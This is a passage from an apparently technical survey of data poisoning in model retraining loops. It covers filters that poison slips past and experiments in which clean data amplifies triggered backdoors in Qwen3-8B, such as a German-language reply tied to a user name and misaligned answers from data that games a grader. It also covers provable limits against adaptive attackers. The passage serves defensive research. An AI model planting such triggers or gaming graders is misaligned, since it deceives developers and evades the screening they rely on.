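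Cai and colleagues tested their filter against model collapse, with no attacker. Its classifier never retrains, so an attacker who returns every round can't corrupt it with later poison. The filter might catch crude planted images, but it would probably miss Wei and Zhang's attack, which changed how often each class appeared without noticeably lowering image quality. A clear picture of a horse would pass the filter whether an honest user or an attacker had selected it. To catch that attack, a developer would have to compare the class shares with a trusted record of what users want.

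Text filters can also miss harmful data. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Diluting poison with clean data

A developer who can't find the poison can still dilute it with clean data, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this can make some poisons more effective. This can happen even though adding clean data always lowers the planted share in the simple recursion for planted material.

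In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a Qwen3-8B model to answer in German and had it continue sequences of numbers for a user called Michael. Its output contained only numbers. A second copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these sequences, never answered ordinary questions in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 sequences that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 sequences alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

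Three other experiments showed the same pattern:

| Poisoned data | Behaviour measured when the trigger is present | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated bird names (Qwen3-8B) | answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a grading test | misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled digits with a white patch | mistakes other patched digits for a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

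Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always appear together, so training can link the hidden behaviour to either. It tends to link it to the task, which rarely comes up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task without the behaviour rule out that link, which leaves the trigger. In their simplified regression model, the fraction of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

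L = 1 / (1 + C/P + C/(D + qN)),

where P and N are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. C and D measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the trigger and to the task. With the paper's illustrative values (C = 1,500 and D = 50), L rises from 3% to 76% when 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples join 5,000 poisoned ones. The authors chose these constants, so the similarity to the measured figures isn't independent evidence for the explanation.

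The kind of clean data matters a lot. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number sequences with general instructions and answers, the German responses disappeared. Replacing only half lowered their rate from 33.6% to between 10.4% and 28.4%. For the misaligned answers, general instructions raised the rate only to 9.7%, and school mathematics problems left it at 6.0%.

Diluting the poison with enough clean data does eventually help. With 100,000 clean sequences, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour, and at very low poison shares, further clean data reduced the effect. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which clean data weakened a poison or made no difference. But a developer who doesn't know how much poison there is can't tell whether more clean data will strengthen or weaken the poison's effect.

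This matters for retraining loops because developers often mix a suspect batch with ordinary output from an earlier model on the same task, and that output is similar to the clean data in the German experiment. Testing the suspect batch alone would then underestimate the danger. Removing anything that identifies one source, such as a distinctive template or tag, before mixing might help. In the German experiment, deleting the names from all the data reduced the effect to zero, but nobody has tested this as a defence when the trigger is unknown. The language experiments used two fairly small models and a single round of fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the behaviour would carry over from one round of retraining to the next.

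### Guarantees against attackers who adapt

A defence that stops known attacks may fail against a new one, so some researchers try to prove a limit on what any attacker can do. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) study a model that updates after every data point. With probability ε, the attacker chooses the next point from an allowed set after seeing everything so far. Otherwise, the point comes from a fixed clean distribution.

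Let θ be the model's parameters, θ′ its parameters after the next update, and ℓ(θ) the harm at θ. Theorem 1 states that for any function λ, the long-run average harm is at most the largest value, over all parameters and all allowed attacks, of

E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ).

The proof works because the λ terms cancel from one update to the next, so only the harm is left in the long-run average. Every choice of λ gives a valid upper limit on that average, and the developer looks for the λ that gives the lowest limit.

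For example, suppose a learner estimates a mean by moving 1% of the way towards each new number. The true mean is 0, and the attacker supplies 5% of the numbers and can't submit any above 10. Taking λ(θ) = 100θ shows that the average estimate can't exceed 0.5. An attacker who always submits 10 reaches this bound, so no other strategy can do better.

Bose and colleagues compute such limits for estimating a mean and for two-class linear classifiers. They then adjust the learning method to balance its ordinary performance against the guaranteed limit. In the example, halving every long-run estimate would reduce the attacker's effect to 0.25, but it would also turn a true mean of 4 into an estimate of 2.

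Their guarantees don't cover a retraining loop, because they assume that the clean data keeps coming from the same distribution. If the other 95% of the numbers came from a bell curve centred on the learner's current estimate, the estimate would drift to 10 instead of stopping at 0.5. If half of all the numbers were fresh real data, it would stop at about 0.9.

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) assumes a limit on how long an attack lasts instead of how many examples it poisons. It also assumes that each example has a trustworthy date, such as the publication date of a news story. The method trains a new classifier in each period on data from the last n periods, and the latest k classifiers vote on every answer. An attack that lasts τ periods can affect at most τ + n − 1 classifiers. Suppose twelve monthly classifiers all agree. If each trained on one month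 of data, an attack of up to five months can't change the answer, however many examples the attacker adds. If each trained on three months of data, the limit is three months.

Wang and Feizi built a benchmark for this method from 191,939 news headlines published over 71 months, on which a classifier predicts the news category. The guarantee works against a short burst of poison, but an attacker who returns every month eventually affects every classifier. A retraining loop also breaks the assumption about dates, because a model that learned from the poison can repeat it in output that carries a later date. A one-month attack can therefore contaminate data long after the attacker has left.

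Neither guarantee therefore applies to a model that trains on its own output. For the idealised curated loop, though, a simple one follows from the argument that Zhao, Fu and Pham use to prove convergence. Compare an attacked loop with an identical one that has no attackers, and let d be the total variation distance between the two models. As in that proof, honest selection multiplies d by at most K, and mixing in reference data multiplies the total by the synthetic share η. Hostile selections, which make up a fraction φ, add at most φ before the mixing, so the next distance is at most

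η[(1 − φ)Kd + φ].

If η(1 − φ)K is below 1, the distance never exceeds ηφ/(1 − η(1 − φ)K), even if the attackers change their strategy every round. With four candidates (K = 4), 20% attackers (φ = 0.2) and 90% reference data (η = 0.1), the limit is about 3 percentage points. With 80% reference data, it is about 11. These limits assume perfect training and unlimited data. They also measure distance from a model that is already kept close to the reference data, not from the model users would like best.
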